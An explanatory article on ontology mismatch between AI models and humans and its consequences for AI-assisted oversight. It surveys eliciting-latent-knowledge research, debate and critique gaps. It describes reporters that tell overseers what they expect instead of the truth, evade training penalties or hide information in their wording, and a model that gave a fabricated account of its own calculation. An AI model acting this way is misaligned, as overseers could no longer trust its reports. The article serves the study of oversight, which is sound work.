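# Ontology mismatch between AI models and humans

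## What ontology mismatch means and what oversight with AI assistants requires

AI researchers have borrowed the term *ontology* from philosophy to mean the set of basic concepts a person or model uses to represent the world. An *ontology mismatch* exists when a statement in one ontology has no simple equivalent in another. Such mismatches matter for AI safety because people already use AI models to explain and check the work of other AI models, and an explanation helps only if its reader has the concepts it uses.

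A person looking into a paper bag of toffees on a warm day thinks of the contents as rigid objects and counts twelve. A model trained to predict video of the bag might not represent objects at all. It might instead track thousands of small parts, each of which sticks to its neighbours more or less firmly and can drift from one lump to another. This description may be excellent for predicting how the bag will sag, but it doesn't include the number of objects. Getting that number requires a rule for grouping parts into objects, and the rule has to cover whether two toffees that have half melted together count as one or two.

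The bag of toffees also illustrates four other terms. The number of toffees is a *latent variable* for the person, a quantity that can't be seen but explains the observations (the bulge, the weight, the rustle). The model's latent variables are the positions of the parts and the strength of the bonds between them. The network's *representation* of a video frame is the pattern of activity in its internal units when it receives that frame. If some identifiable part or direction of the activity rises and falls with the stickiness of the toffee, stickiness is a *feature*. A *direction* is a fixed weighting across many units, and the definition of a feature includes directions because single units are poor labels for concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, reports that individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts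 that look unrelated to a person.

*Concept* is the loosest of these words. The same review counts any coherent, reusable unit of information in a network as a concept, whether or not it has a natural human description. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), which argues for learning about models by conversing with them, gives a more mechanical definition. It defines a machine concept as a property whose value for any input is determined by some function of the machine. "The machine refuses to answer" and "neuron 1383 fires" both qualify. By that standard, every network has a huge number of concepts that people lack, and nearly all of them are of no interest. The ones worth worrying about are those the model's behaviour depends on.

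### Three situations that go by one name

A model may lack a concept that people have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gave an example in a comment on an essay by Wentworth (2024), *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, he wrote, but it might have nothing that corresponds to "easy to understand", since ease is not a fact about the environment and the AI may have nothing like effort. It might instead sort problems by how they yield to seven different categories of method. (He added that a mapping might turn up after all.)

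A model may also have the human concept and make its own predictions without it. Suppose the toffee model has trained on human text as well as video. It can then predict what people would say about the bag, including the number they would give, while still using only small parts to forecast the sagging. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a broader example, an AI that makes long-range forecasts from unfamiliar principles about memes and sociology, with no reference to what any individual believes or wants. Such an AI could translate its principles into predictions about individuals. But a fluent answer in human words might come from what the AI has learned about how people talk rather than from the variables behind its forecast, and the words would look the same either way.

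Finally, a model may use a concept that people lack, a *machine-only concept*. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, draw human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, with machine-only concepts in the part of the machine set outside the overlap. They also doubt that the concepts in the overlap match exactly. For example, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity correlated well with the sentiment of a text. The label "sentiment neuron" was reasonable, but it can lead people to assume that the network's concept of sentiment is the same as ours. Hewitt and colleagues expect careful inspection to show systematic differences in most such cases.

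Machine-only concepts vary in how hard they are for humans to understand, and some lack only a name. English has no word for the Dutch *gezelligheid*, which covers warmth, cosiness and sometimes friendship in company, but an English speaker can understand it after a minute's explanation and perhaps some experience of it. A model could likewise have concepts that we have no words for but could easily learn.

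Others are *reachable*, meaning that people could build them from concepts they already have, given teaching and effort. The best example, recounted by Hewitt and colleagues, comes from chess. Schut and others developed a way to find concepts beyond human chess knowledge in AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player, and taught them to four leading grandmasters. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* sets out a test for whether such teaching has worked. A tester shows the person new cases, asks for the value of the concept in each, and compares the answers with the machine's. A person whose answers match the machine's on new chess positions has learned something of the concept, whatever words they use for it.

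In this debate, an *alien concept* is a machine-only concept that matters to the model's behaviour and that people could not grasp even with good explanations and tools. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls such concepts "effectively untranslatable" and conjectures that few or none are vital to what models do. A search found no example that researchers agree on. The usual candidates have not been shown to be beyond human understanding. For example, AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 startled expert players. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that a general pattern behind the move has not yet been understood, but people might still come to understand it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) similarly argues that a machine may propose a scientific hypothesis that no research community would have thought of,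 and that investigators can still express and evaluate it once they see it.

The only available example is hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which a model's computation may not consist of anything a person would recognise as an abstraction, and is neither finer-grained than human thought (atoms where we see tables) nor coarser. In 2021 they suggested that large language models might already do some of their thinking in ways that have no short explanation. This would be hard to establish, because a failure to explain a concept could as easily mean that the explanation was poor as that people cannot grasp the concept.

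### Why people would need AI assistants

Overseeing an AI system means judging what it does and correcting it where necessary, which is straightforward when people can follow its work. Christiano and colleagues consider a system that chooses among sequences of actions too complicated for anyone to trace. People can then judge a plan only by its apparent results, which may look good even when the plan is bad.

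Efforts to improve human understanding may not be enough for it to catch up with AI models, because training a model to predict may take less compute than training one to explain. Christiano and colleagues compare a future, stronger version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The explaining model could well take much more compute to train. If biology developed this way, people might have excellent predictive models but understand little about why their predictions are right. There would be no particular reason to expect human science, at its ordinary pace, to keep up.

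In *AI-assisted oversight*, people judge an AI system's work with the help of explanations, critiques or answers from AI models. The *AI assistant* is the model that gives this help, and it may be the same model whose work is being judged. Each form of help depends in a different way on concepts that people and the assistant share.

Suppose the assistant answers questions, and the overseer asks in ordinary language whether the bag contains anything besides toffee. For the answer to be useful, the question must correspond to something in the model's description of the world, and training must have produced an assistant that uses this correspondence. The overseer does not need to share the model's other concepts. For example, someone who learns that a camera is not showing what is really in the room can reject the plan that caused this without understanding how the tampering works. Christiano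 and colleagues argue that honest answers to such narrow, unambiguous questions may be enough for safety, even with very capable systems.

Criticising a piece of work is easier in one respect than explaining it, because the assistant has to convey only the flaw and not the whole work. People often recognise a mistake that they could never have found. But every serious flaw must show up somewhere in terms the overseer can check. An overseer can check the claim that the bottom of the bag will tear before they reach the door, but not a flaw that consists of some relation among thousands of sticky parts and has no consequence that anyone has a word for.

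In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling share roughly the same hope, that a hard task can be broken into smaller and smaller subtasks until a person can evaluate the smallest directly. If two debaters disagree about whether a bag holds eleven toffees or twelve, they can direct the judge to the half-melted pair they count differently, and the judge can look. This assumes that disputes can be reduced to claims the judge understands. If the last step depends on a concept the judge lacks, the judge must either learn it during the debate or go by which side sounds better.

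### From ontological crises to trained models

The problem predates the AI systems that now make it pressing, and it began as a question about goals. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asked what happens to a goal that refers to things in an agent's model of the world when the agent adopts a better model. In his example, an agent that uses classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum mechanics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not refer to them at all. The goal is then no longer defined in terms of the agent's model, which De Blanc called an ontological crisis.

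De Blanc proposed translating the goal into the new ontology. If U assigns a value to each state in the old ontology, and φ maps each state of the new ontology to a probability distribution over states of the old one, then the composition U∘φ assigns values to the new states. To find φ, he searched for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that would let either model stand in for the other as closely as possible, both in how states change after an action and in what the sensors show. He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then discovers that there are five. The best of ten runs of a simple hill-climbing search matched the ends to the ends and split the new middle position about equally between the two old interior ones. The translated goal gave the right-hand end a value of 1 and everywhere else 0, as desired.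 De Blanc called the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large ontologies. He also remarked that a programmer who writes a goal by hand must understand the ontology, and may not be able to understand one that an agent has learned from experience.

That remark grew into the *ontology identification problem*. Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment and other subjects, develops the problem in an entry of the same name, using the example of an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. In the companion entry *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) explains that this goal is deliberately precise, since diamond is carbon whose atoms each bond to four other carbon atoms. Even so, the programmers may not know what carbon ultimately consists of, or they may know this but not know where carbon appears inside the agent's model.

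Fixing the ontology in advance does not help. Arbital describes an agent that is meant to maximise diamond but can only consider universes made of classical atoms. When it meets the evidence for quantum physics, its simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its webcam. The agent then tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside the simulation. Even a successful translation of the goal into a new ontology requires decisions that the original goal does not settle. For example, carbon-14 bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and nothing in the original goal determines whether it counts. Arbital also predicted that the problem would arise well before any AI discovered new physics, since a more efficient way of representing diamonds would be enough to cause it.

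The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied the problem in models trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network step by step to reduce its errors. Its December 2021 report, by Christiano and colleagues, credits de Blanc with the first write-up of the problem they knew of. The accompanying announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The emphasis had shifted from writing a goal into an agent to getting honest answers from a trained model, and the report set aside cases like carbon-14 to concentrate on questions with unambiguous answers.

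### Four positions

Researchers disagree about how serious ontology mismatch will become. Some think strong models will outgrow human concepts, at least in areas that matter for safety. Others think different minds arrive at shared concepts because they model the same world, so most human ideas will have a faithful and fairly short translation inside a strong AI. A third group expects machines to have their own concepts but thinks people can learn the important ones. A fourth thinks oversight can work without shared concepts, as long as people can get reliable answers about the consequences they care about.

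## How a mismatch could make an assistant's explanations unreliable

All four positions respond to the same possible failure. An assistant trained to answer people's questions may learn to give the answers people expect, even when the model's own forecasts imply different ones. Christiano and colleagues use an imaginary building called the SmartVault to explain how this could happen. The building holds a diamond, a camera, and many sensors and motors for stopping thieves.

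### The SmartVault

The owner can watch the camera but doesn't know how to operate the motors, so an AI system operates them. The system's main part is a *predictor*, which takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera would show if the vault carried them out. People rate some of these forecast videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches a huge number of action sequences for one whose forecast would get a high rating.

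Most of the action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might shut the door to keep a thief out. Another might let the thief swap the diamond for a glass copy, or feed the camera a recording of an undisturbed room. The forecast videos look the same in each case and get the same rating, so the search may well choose a sequence that only makes the diamond look safe. Extra cameras would help, ideally ones that watch each other. But a sufficiently capable system might get around those too, and Christiano and colleagues don't want owners to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

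Developers would rather learn from the predictor what happened. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond after a theft, something in its internal activity must reflect the trick with the camera. Developers have no formal definition of what a model knows. Their rough working test is whether some feature of the computation reliably tracks a fact about the world and improves the model's predictions by doing so. To extract such facts, they add a *reporter*, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal activity and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

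Training the reporter requires questions with known answers, and people can't answer questions about plans they don't understand. The developers can first have a weak AI run the vault. Its plans are simple and its attempts at tampering are obvious, so people can answer questions about them confidently. The developers then train the reporter on these easy cases and hope that it will also answer truthfully in the hard ones.

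To examine this hope, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with *Bayes nets*. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow means that one variable depends on another. A procedure called inference takes the values of some variables and calculates probabilities for the rest. The human's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net instead has a separate variable for every position (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever is at that position.

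A *direct translator* is a reporter that converts the predictor's variables into the human's. When asked where the diamond is, it searches the positions for the diamond, then checks which of the human's options covers those coordinates. A *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person would believe after seeing them, then reports that belief. Here is how the two would answer "Where is the diamond?" in three situations.

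| What happens | Forecast video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The motors stop the thief | Diamond on pedestal | In the vault | In the vault |
| The thief escapes in full view | Empty pedestal | In a robber's pack | In a robber's pack |
| The thief escapes behind a faked video | Diamond on pedestal | In a robber's pack | In the vault |

The training data contain no cases like the faked video, because people can't label them correctly. The two reporters give identical answers on everything else, so the data don't steer gradient descent toward one rather than the other. Labeling mistakes favor the simulator, because it reproduces them while the translator is penalized for answering correctly. Even one mistake in a billion training examples could make the translator score worse than the simulator. Christiano and colleagues think developers could probably find the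 few examples that make the difference, then relabel or discard them.

Better data may not be enough to separate a reporter that answers honestly from one that imitates a human observer. A trusted person might operate the vault by hand, try to fool the other observers, and then label the video with what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only for numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong, but one that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred, always matches the labels. That reporter will still miss an attack based on some fact about transistors that no person knows.

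AI assistants could teach the operator about transistors. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and competent, but explaining may still take far more resources than predicting, as in the AlphaFold comparison. A reporter can then imitate the best-taught person those resources can produce, and fail wherever the predictor has learned more than that person.

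A more speculative method, *imitative generalisation*, skips the teaching and searches for the change to a person's model of the world that would most improve that person's forecasts. Ontology mismatch is a problem for this method because the best model for forecasting may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". A person who adopted that model could predict the video very well but would have no way to label anything else.

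### Why distance favours the simulator

If the two reporters do equally well on the data, then whichever is easier for training to find is likely to win. A human simulator has to contain the human's model of the world and a way of drawing conclusions from it. That is a lot, but the amount doesn't depend on what the predictor is like. A direct translator needs only a rule for each human concept, and when the predictor records what is at each position, the rule for "in the vault" is very short. It gets longer as the predictor's variables move further from the human's. Christiano and colleagues picture a predictor that describes the room in terms of rigid bodies, then one that uses molecules, then atoms, then fields, with a reporter that has to say how many people are in the room. (They consider this ladder of physical theories a convenient picture, not a likely form of mismatch.)

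As an invented example, suppose a human simulator always needs 400 units of computation, while a direct translator needs 50 units for every layer of abstraction between the predictor's variables and the human's. With three layers, the translator needs only 150 units. With eight, the two need the same amount. From nine layers on, the translator needs at least 450 units, so a training process that favours solutions requiring less computation will produce the simulator.

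A predictor that has learned from human behaviour already contains much of what a simulator needs, and Christiano and colleagues think it almost inevitable that a reporter trained jointly with such a predictor will reuse it. If this reduced the simulator's figure to 100, it would be lower than the translator's from three layers on. But if strong models keep most human concepts, the distance might stay at one or two layers however capable they become, and the translator would keep its advantage. Much of the disagreement over ontology mismatch is about how fast the translator's figure rises.

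The original report also works through a more exact case, using Conway's Game of Life. In this grid of cells, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell with three live neighbours comes to life, and all other cells are dead at the next step. The predictor tracks individual cells. People see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects, such as a size-5 object that moves diagonally or a size-4 object that stays still. They also have a catch-all category, "active", for patterns that confuse them.

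A translator for this world has to store the exact arrangement of cells behind each kind of object and look for it in the grid. If the objects had ten times as many cells, it would need to store and match ten times as much. Christiano and colleagues argue that the human's rules for how objects move and collide would grow more slowly than that. They also assume that people's observations would become coarser as the objects got larger. Under those conditions, the simulator eventually needs less storage and less time than the translator, even though the predictor's world has simple laws and every human question has an exact answer in terms of cells.

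### Penalties and how a simulator could escape them

One response is to add a training penalty that is meant to be larger for the simulator. Developers can train the reporter to minimise its errors plus λ times this penalty, where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Since both reporters make the same errors, the penalty decides between them. Christiano and colleagues tried several penalties in a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a possible world where it fails. The builder's method has to work in every world that the breaker can plausibly describe.

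A penalty on complexity favors a translator over a simulator only if the definitions the translator needs are shorter than the human model the simulator must contain, which is the same comparison as in the toy case. Developers could train a separate reporter for a single question, so that the translator would need only a few definitions while the simulator would still need nearly all of the human model. But the breaker can make the predictor larger and stranger until even one definition is longer than the whole human model.

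Developers could penalise computation time instead. The predictor has already worked out what is happening, so a translator can look up the results, whereas a simulator must reason through the human's whole model to answer even one question. The breaker replies that looking things up is also slow when the predictor has 10 trillion variables, and that human reasoning may be quick in the cases used for training. Harder cases don't necessarily help, because a situation that depended on reading an encrypted message, for example, might be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues found this reply less convincing than the others and thought that a cleverly chosen data set might still give the translator the advantage.

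Penalising the use of variables that the predictor computes late should also favour a translator over a simulator. A simulator needs the finished video, which the predictor computes last, while a translator can use earlier variables. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen later rips. A translator can answer that the diamond has gone as soon as the predictor has computed that the theft takes place. A simulator also needs the later computation of whether the screen will rip where a person can see it.

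The breaker describes a more careful thief, who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the thief has tampered with the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether the thief will steal it. A bad reporter can answer that the diamond is safe using only the variables up to that point, which are even earlier than the ones the translator uses.

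Another penalty applies to reporters that would work with many different predictors. A translator's dictionary fits only one predictor, but a simulator will work with any predictor that represents the video in the same way. A simulator could escape this penalty by checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if it isn't. This check is simple if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of vast numbers of atoms under a few physical laws might.

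The last penalty is for inconsistency between answers to different cases, which the report illustrates with a numerical example. Suppose that when a thief comes, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the theft and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. Some action plans have a property that looks harmless but helps to corrupt the camera, such as reading one memory location over and over. The predictor's variables capture this effect, so for plans with the property it puts the chance of tampering at 49%, and the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person sees no significance in the property and still considers tampering and a successful defence equally unlikely, at 1% each.

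So whenever the diamond looks safe, the person thinks tampering and a successful defence explain it equally well. Across all the plans with the property, a human simulator reports tampering in 25% of cases and a successful defence in 25%, but both together in only 0.5%, compared with about 6% if the two were unrelated. A direct translator reports tampering in 49%, a successful defence in 1%, and both in about 0.5%, which is the rate expected if the two were unrelated. The simulator's answers look wrong to a person only when many are considered together.

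A simulator could learn to hide the pattern by adjusting its answers in the opposite direction. To do this, it must identify where people's forecasts go wrong, which seems to require running the enormous predictor many times. The breaker proposes using a medium-sized model instead. If the human's model has size N, the medium-sized one 2N and the predictor a trillion times N, the simulator can run the medium-sized model as often as needed and still use very little compute compared with translation. Christiano and colleagues say their argument here is far from conclusive, and they think some consistency check might yet give the translator a large advantage.

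Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the game to the public. According to its *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"), ARC received 197 proposals, gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and gave 24 more honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. A prize meant that a proposal got past every counterexample ARC had published, so that ARC had to think of a new one, not that the proposal had solved the problem.

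Sixteen of the prizes went to versions of one idea, which was to reward a reporter when its answers are useful to another AI, for instance in reconstructing the predictor's internal activity. A human simulator discards most of that activity, so its answers should be little help. The counterexample is a reporter that encodes information in its choice of words. If developers took steps to prevent that, it could encode the information in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The other AI would get the information, but people would still get a false picture of the vault.

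Sam Marks proposed that the reporter's answers should change smoothly as the world changes. In a series of thefts, for example, the fake screen might go up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. The simulator would report a theft nine times and then report that all is well, although the tenth theft is almost the same as the ninth. But it is difficult to measure how much the world has changed. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely alters its internal state but greatly changes what that state represents. A truthful translator's answers would then have to change abruptly, and a penalty on abrupt changes would count against it.

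Another group of proposals would train a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and update the reporter at every step. This resembles a view that ARC considers common among machine-learning researchers, that a model which is honest early in training will stay honest because small updates are enough to keep it so. ARC replied that a predictor may acquire a new way of forecasting partway through. Although the new method contributes little at first, training has to build a translator for it from scratch, and adding a simulator for that part alone may be easier. The reporter would then translate in some situations and simulate in others, depending on how the predictor stores the relevant facts. Of all the failures in the prize round, this seems the most realistic and the hardest to notice, since the reporter would have a long record of truthful answers.

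These counterexamples describe things that could happen in training, but none comes with evidence that they do, and a method that fails in the worst case may still work on actual models. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution to the worst case exists. Whether or not one exists, a reporter's perfect score on questions people can check is weak evidence about its answers to questions they can't check.

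### Cheap truth

Suppose developers could rule out the human simulator and guarantee that the reporter translates using a dictionary that links each human word to something in the predictor's network. One objection, from logic, is that even this would not be enough. Training rewards the reporter when its answers match the ones people give. A great many dictionaries may produce matching answers, but only one of them links "diamond" to the part of the network that represents diamonds.

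In the toffee example, the dictionary's entry for "toffee" is a rule for grouping thousands of sticky parts into objects. Many different rules will give a count of twelve for a particular bag. Training that rewards only a match with the person's count does not favor the rule that groups parts according to where the toffee actually holds together. If the person miscounts and writes down eleven, a worse rule may score higher. Speakers of two human languages can object to a bad translation between them, but the predictor never objects when its concepts are mistranslated.

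More bags would eliminate many of the bad rules, since a rule that gives the right count by luck will sooner or later fail. But a reporter could use a general recipe that works out which answer people expect and constructs a reading of the network that makes this answer true. Such constructions are possible in principle, because Gödel's completeness theorem establishes that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about objects and their properties, has some interpretation that makes them all true. A reporter that followed the recipe would count as a translator but would tell people nothing they didn't already believe.

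One reply is to require a single short dictionary, fixed in advance and used for every question. This excludes the recipe, which needs a new reading whenever the expected answer changes. But it is another complexity penalty, and it fails in the same circumstances, when the correct dictionary is very long. Another reply is to judge the reporter by how it reads the network as well as by its answers. Researchers who had worked out what part of the network does could train the reporter on their findings, and they could follow each concept from when it first appears in training. The reporter would be at most as good as the researchers' readings, and it would copy any systematic mistakes in them.

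### What models give as explanations

Language models explain their own work when asked, and in simple cases researchers can compare the explanation with the computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such a comparison for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The researchers identified features inside the model and traced how these influence one another as the model works from a question to an answer.

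Anthropic researchers asked a model to add 36 and 59. The model used several paths at the same time. One path roughly estimated the total while another worked out the last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide, and so found its own method.

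This is how a human simulator would answer. Yet the mismatch is slight, because anyone can understand the model's real method from a single sentence. If models simulate human explanations because translating their own methods is difficult, this model should have translated easily. Training seems not to have rewarded an accurate explanation, since the training text contained only the human one. The case therefore suggests that explanations can be wrong even when a model's concepts are easy to understand. It provides no evidence that a larger mismatch makes explanations worse, and it doesn't show that the model had the correct explanation available and withheld it. The part of the computation that produces explanations may have had no access to the part that adds, whereas ARC's reporter works directly from the predictor's internal activity.

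Other models also seem not to use the school method. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a generalised helix, a shape like a coiled spring. The models appear to add two numbers by manipulating their helices to produce the helix for the sum, much as one adds hours by turning the hand of a clock. Most people could follow this method, though they would need a diagram.

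Some explanations fail in a more ordinary way, in that the model may not have done the work it describes. Anthropic researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily calculate. Claude wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no sign of this inside the model. When they supplied a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and produced steps that led to the hint. On an easier problem that involved the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its internal ones. The researchers could have missed the cosine calculation, because their method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts. In 2025, it took a few hours of human effort to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words, so an overseer could not have routinely checked explanations this way.

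Researchers have also begun to build something closer to ARC's reporter. Activation Oracles are models that take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an opinion piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a model trained to explain in this way might, for example, report that another model was reasoning about being evaluated when the activity it read encodes nothing of the kind. The piece raises this as a concern, not a finding, but it is the right thing to test for, because access to a model's internal activity makes direct translation possible without guaranteeing it. A human simulator can have the same access and not use it.

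### Flaws a model can detect but not describe

An overseer who relies on critiques needs to know whether a model can describe the flaws it can detect. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) proposes measuring this by comparing three scores for the same model. Generation (G) is the average quality of the model's answers. Discrimination (D) is the quality of the answer the model judges best among several it has written. Critique (C) is the quality of the answer chosen based on how severe a flaw the model's written critiques reveal, with a person checking that each critique is valid.

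Suppose G is 60, D is 75 and C is 68. The 15-point gap between G and D means the model can recognise better work than it usually produces. The 8-point gap between G and C is the part of this that its critiques can convey to a person. The remaining 7 points, D minus C, are known as the CD gap, and they represent flaws that affect the model's judgement but that its critiques don't convey. A serious ontology mismatch should produce a large CD gap, but so might other things, such as poor training in how to write critiques. A large gap would therefore be a reason to investigate, but wouldn't establish that there is a mismatch.

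On three synthetic tasks (adding numbers, putting words in alphabetical order, and a set of reading-comprehension questions called RACE), Saunders and colleagues found a negative CD gap, meaning that critiques (C) did better than the model's own judgement (D). They attribute this partly to how they measured C. The person who checks the critiques knows which ones are valid, which gives C a source of correct answers that D lacks. They still concluded overall that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not express as critiques.

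Those results are dated because they come from models far weaker than today's and from tasks whose flaws have simple names, such as a wrong digit or a word out of order. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) suggests that a model may have trouble criticising its own work because a model aware of a flaw would not have produced it. If that were strictly true, G and D would be equal. It seems too strong, because people regularly find mistakes in their own drafts, and checking a finished answer can be easier than writing one. The argument is also about whether a model can detect its flaws, whereas ontology mismatch concerns whether it can describe the ones it detects. The most useful measurement now would be the CD gap of a current model on work that its human judges cannot do themselves.

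### When a debate is too long and when it lacks the words

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a serious problem with debate, which they called *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater presents an argument with a very large number of steps, at least one of which is false. The honest debater can tell that the conclusion is wrong, but neither debater knows where the mistake is. Almost every step the judge checks is correct, so the honest debater can't show the judge why the argument fails.

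For example, a quick test can show that a very large number is not prime without revealing any of its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, divides the possible factors into a million ranges, and asserts that each range contains no factor. An opponent who has run the test knows that at least one of these assertions is false, but finding it would mean factoring the number, which may be practically impossible. A judge who checks one range at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong. The opponent could show the judge the quick test, but a dispute over the safety of a complicated machine may have no such test.

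In *prover-estimator debate*, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2025, one model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each of these a probability. The prover can then challenge a probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. The estimator no longer has to find the false step, because it can attach a little doubt to every step, and a million small doubts add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An honest debater can then win without much more computing power than its opponent. This guarantee requires a true claim to have at least one supporting argument whose conclusion still holds when the probabilities of its steps are slightly wrong. Nobody knows how many of the questions that matter for safety meet this condition.

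Obfuscated arguments are hard to judge because they are long. A schoolchild could understand every assertion about the million ranges, and a judge with unlimited time would find the false one. Under an ontology mismatch, even a judge with unlimited time can fail if the last step depends on a concept the judge lacks. Prover-estimator debate doesn't help here, because someone must still judge the claims at the bottom, and the judge can't learn what a claim means from the probability attached to it.

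An argument can be too long for a judge to follow, or it can rely on a concept the judge lacks, and these two problems overlap. A debater could define an unfamiliar concept in terms the judge already has, but if the definition ran to a hundred thousand clauses, the judge would be no better off than without it. Although the obstacle there is in principle length, in practice it is a mismatch. An experiment could help tell the two problems apart by giving some judges more time and teaching others the concept. If extra time improves their verdicts, the argument was too long. If only the teaching does, the judges lacked a concept they could learn. If neither helps, the concept may be alien to the judges, or the teaching may just have been bad.

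## The case that strong models will outgrow human concepts

A reporter is more likely to become a human simulator the further the predictor's concepts are from ours. Some researchers expect that distance to grow as models get stronger. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. The world contains useful patterns that people do not use.
2. Training rewards a model for using them.
3. Models keep to human concepts mainly because they imitate human text, and this influence weakens when developers train them on outcomes or when they pass human ability.
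4. So the most capable models will rely on machine-only concepts.

The first two claims have fairly good evidence, at least in narrow domains. The conclusion depends most on the claim about imitation, which has the least support.

### Patterns that people do not see

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered so slightly that people notice no difference, but a model now gets it wrong. For instance, an image classifier may label a photograph of a dog as a cat, even though the photograph looks unchanged to people. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that such errors come from real patterns in photographs that people can't see but that help classifiers label ordinary images. Many researchers had regarded the errors as quirks of the networks.

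Suppose a classifier has to tell dogs (y = +1) from cats (y = −1). A feature f gives each image x a number, and it is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, which means f(x) tends to be higher for dogs than for cats. It is also robust if the average stays above zero when an adversary makes the most damaging small change to every image. In an invented example, these changes might lower the average from 0.5 to 0.4 for ear shape and from 0.5 to −0.3 for a faint texture. Both features help with ordinary photographs, but only ear shape is robust.

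To find out how much the fragile features matter, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered the pixels of each photograph until a trained classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labeled it with that class. To a person, the resulting collection looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. The researchers then trained new networks on this collection and tested them on unaltered photographs with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the networks were right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger collection, they were right 87.9% of the time, compared with 96.6% after normal training. Apart from a small contribution from visible features, the networks must have learned to do this from the invisible alterations.

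Later work suggests that these patterns may reflect the training method more than the world. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, pointed out that the original experiments used only networks that learn from labels. They tried the same features with three other methods, in which a network learns to match altered copies of a picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove noise. For each kind of feature, they divided a network's accuracy with those features by its accuracy with whole images, and took the lowest ratio across the four methods. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the fragile ones. They concluded that the fragile features are shortcuts that suit one way of training. However, they had extracted the features from classifiers that learned from labels, so their test could not detect invisible patterns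 that other kinds of network might use.

Some adversarial examples may involve no pattern at all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes those that exploit fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one set of weights. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), many fragile features are closely linked to robust ones and may be easier to interpret than the alterations suggest. So an apparent machine-only concept may be a mistake, or a faint trace of something people already recognise.

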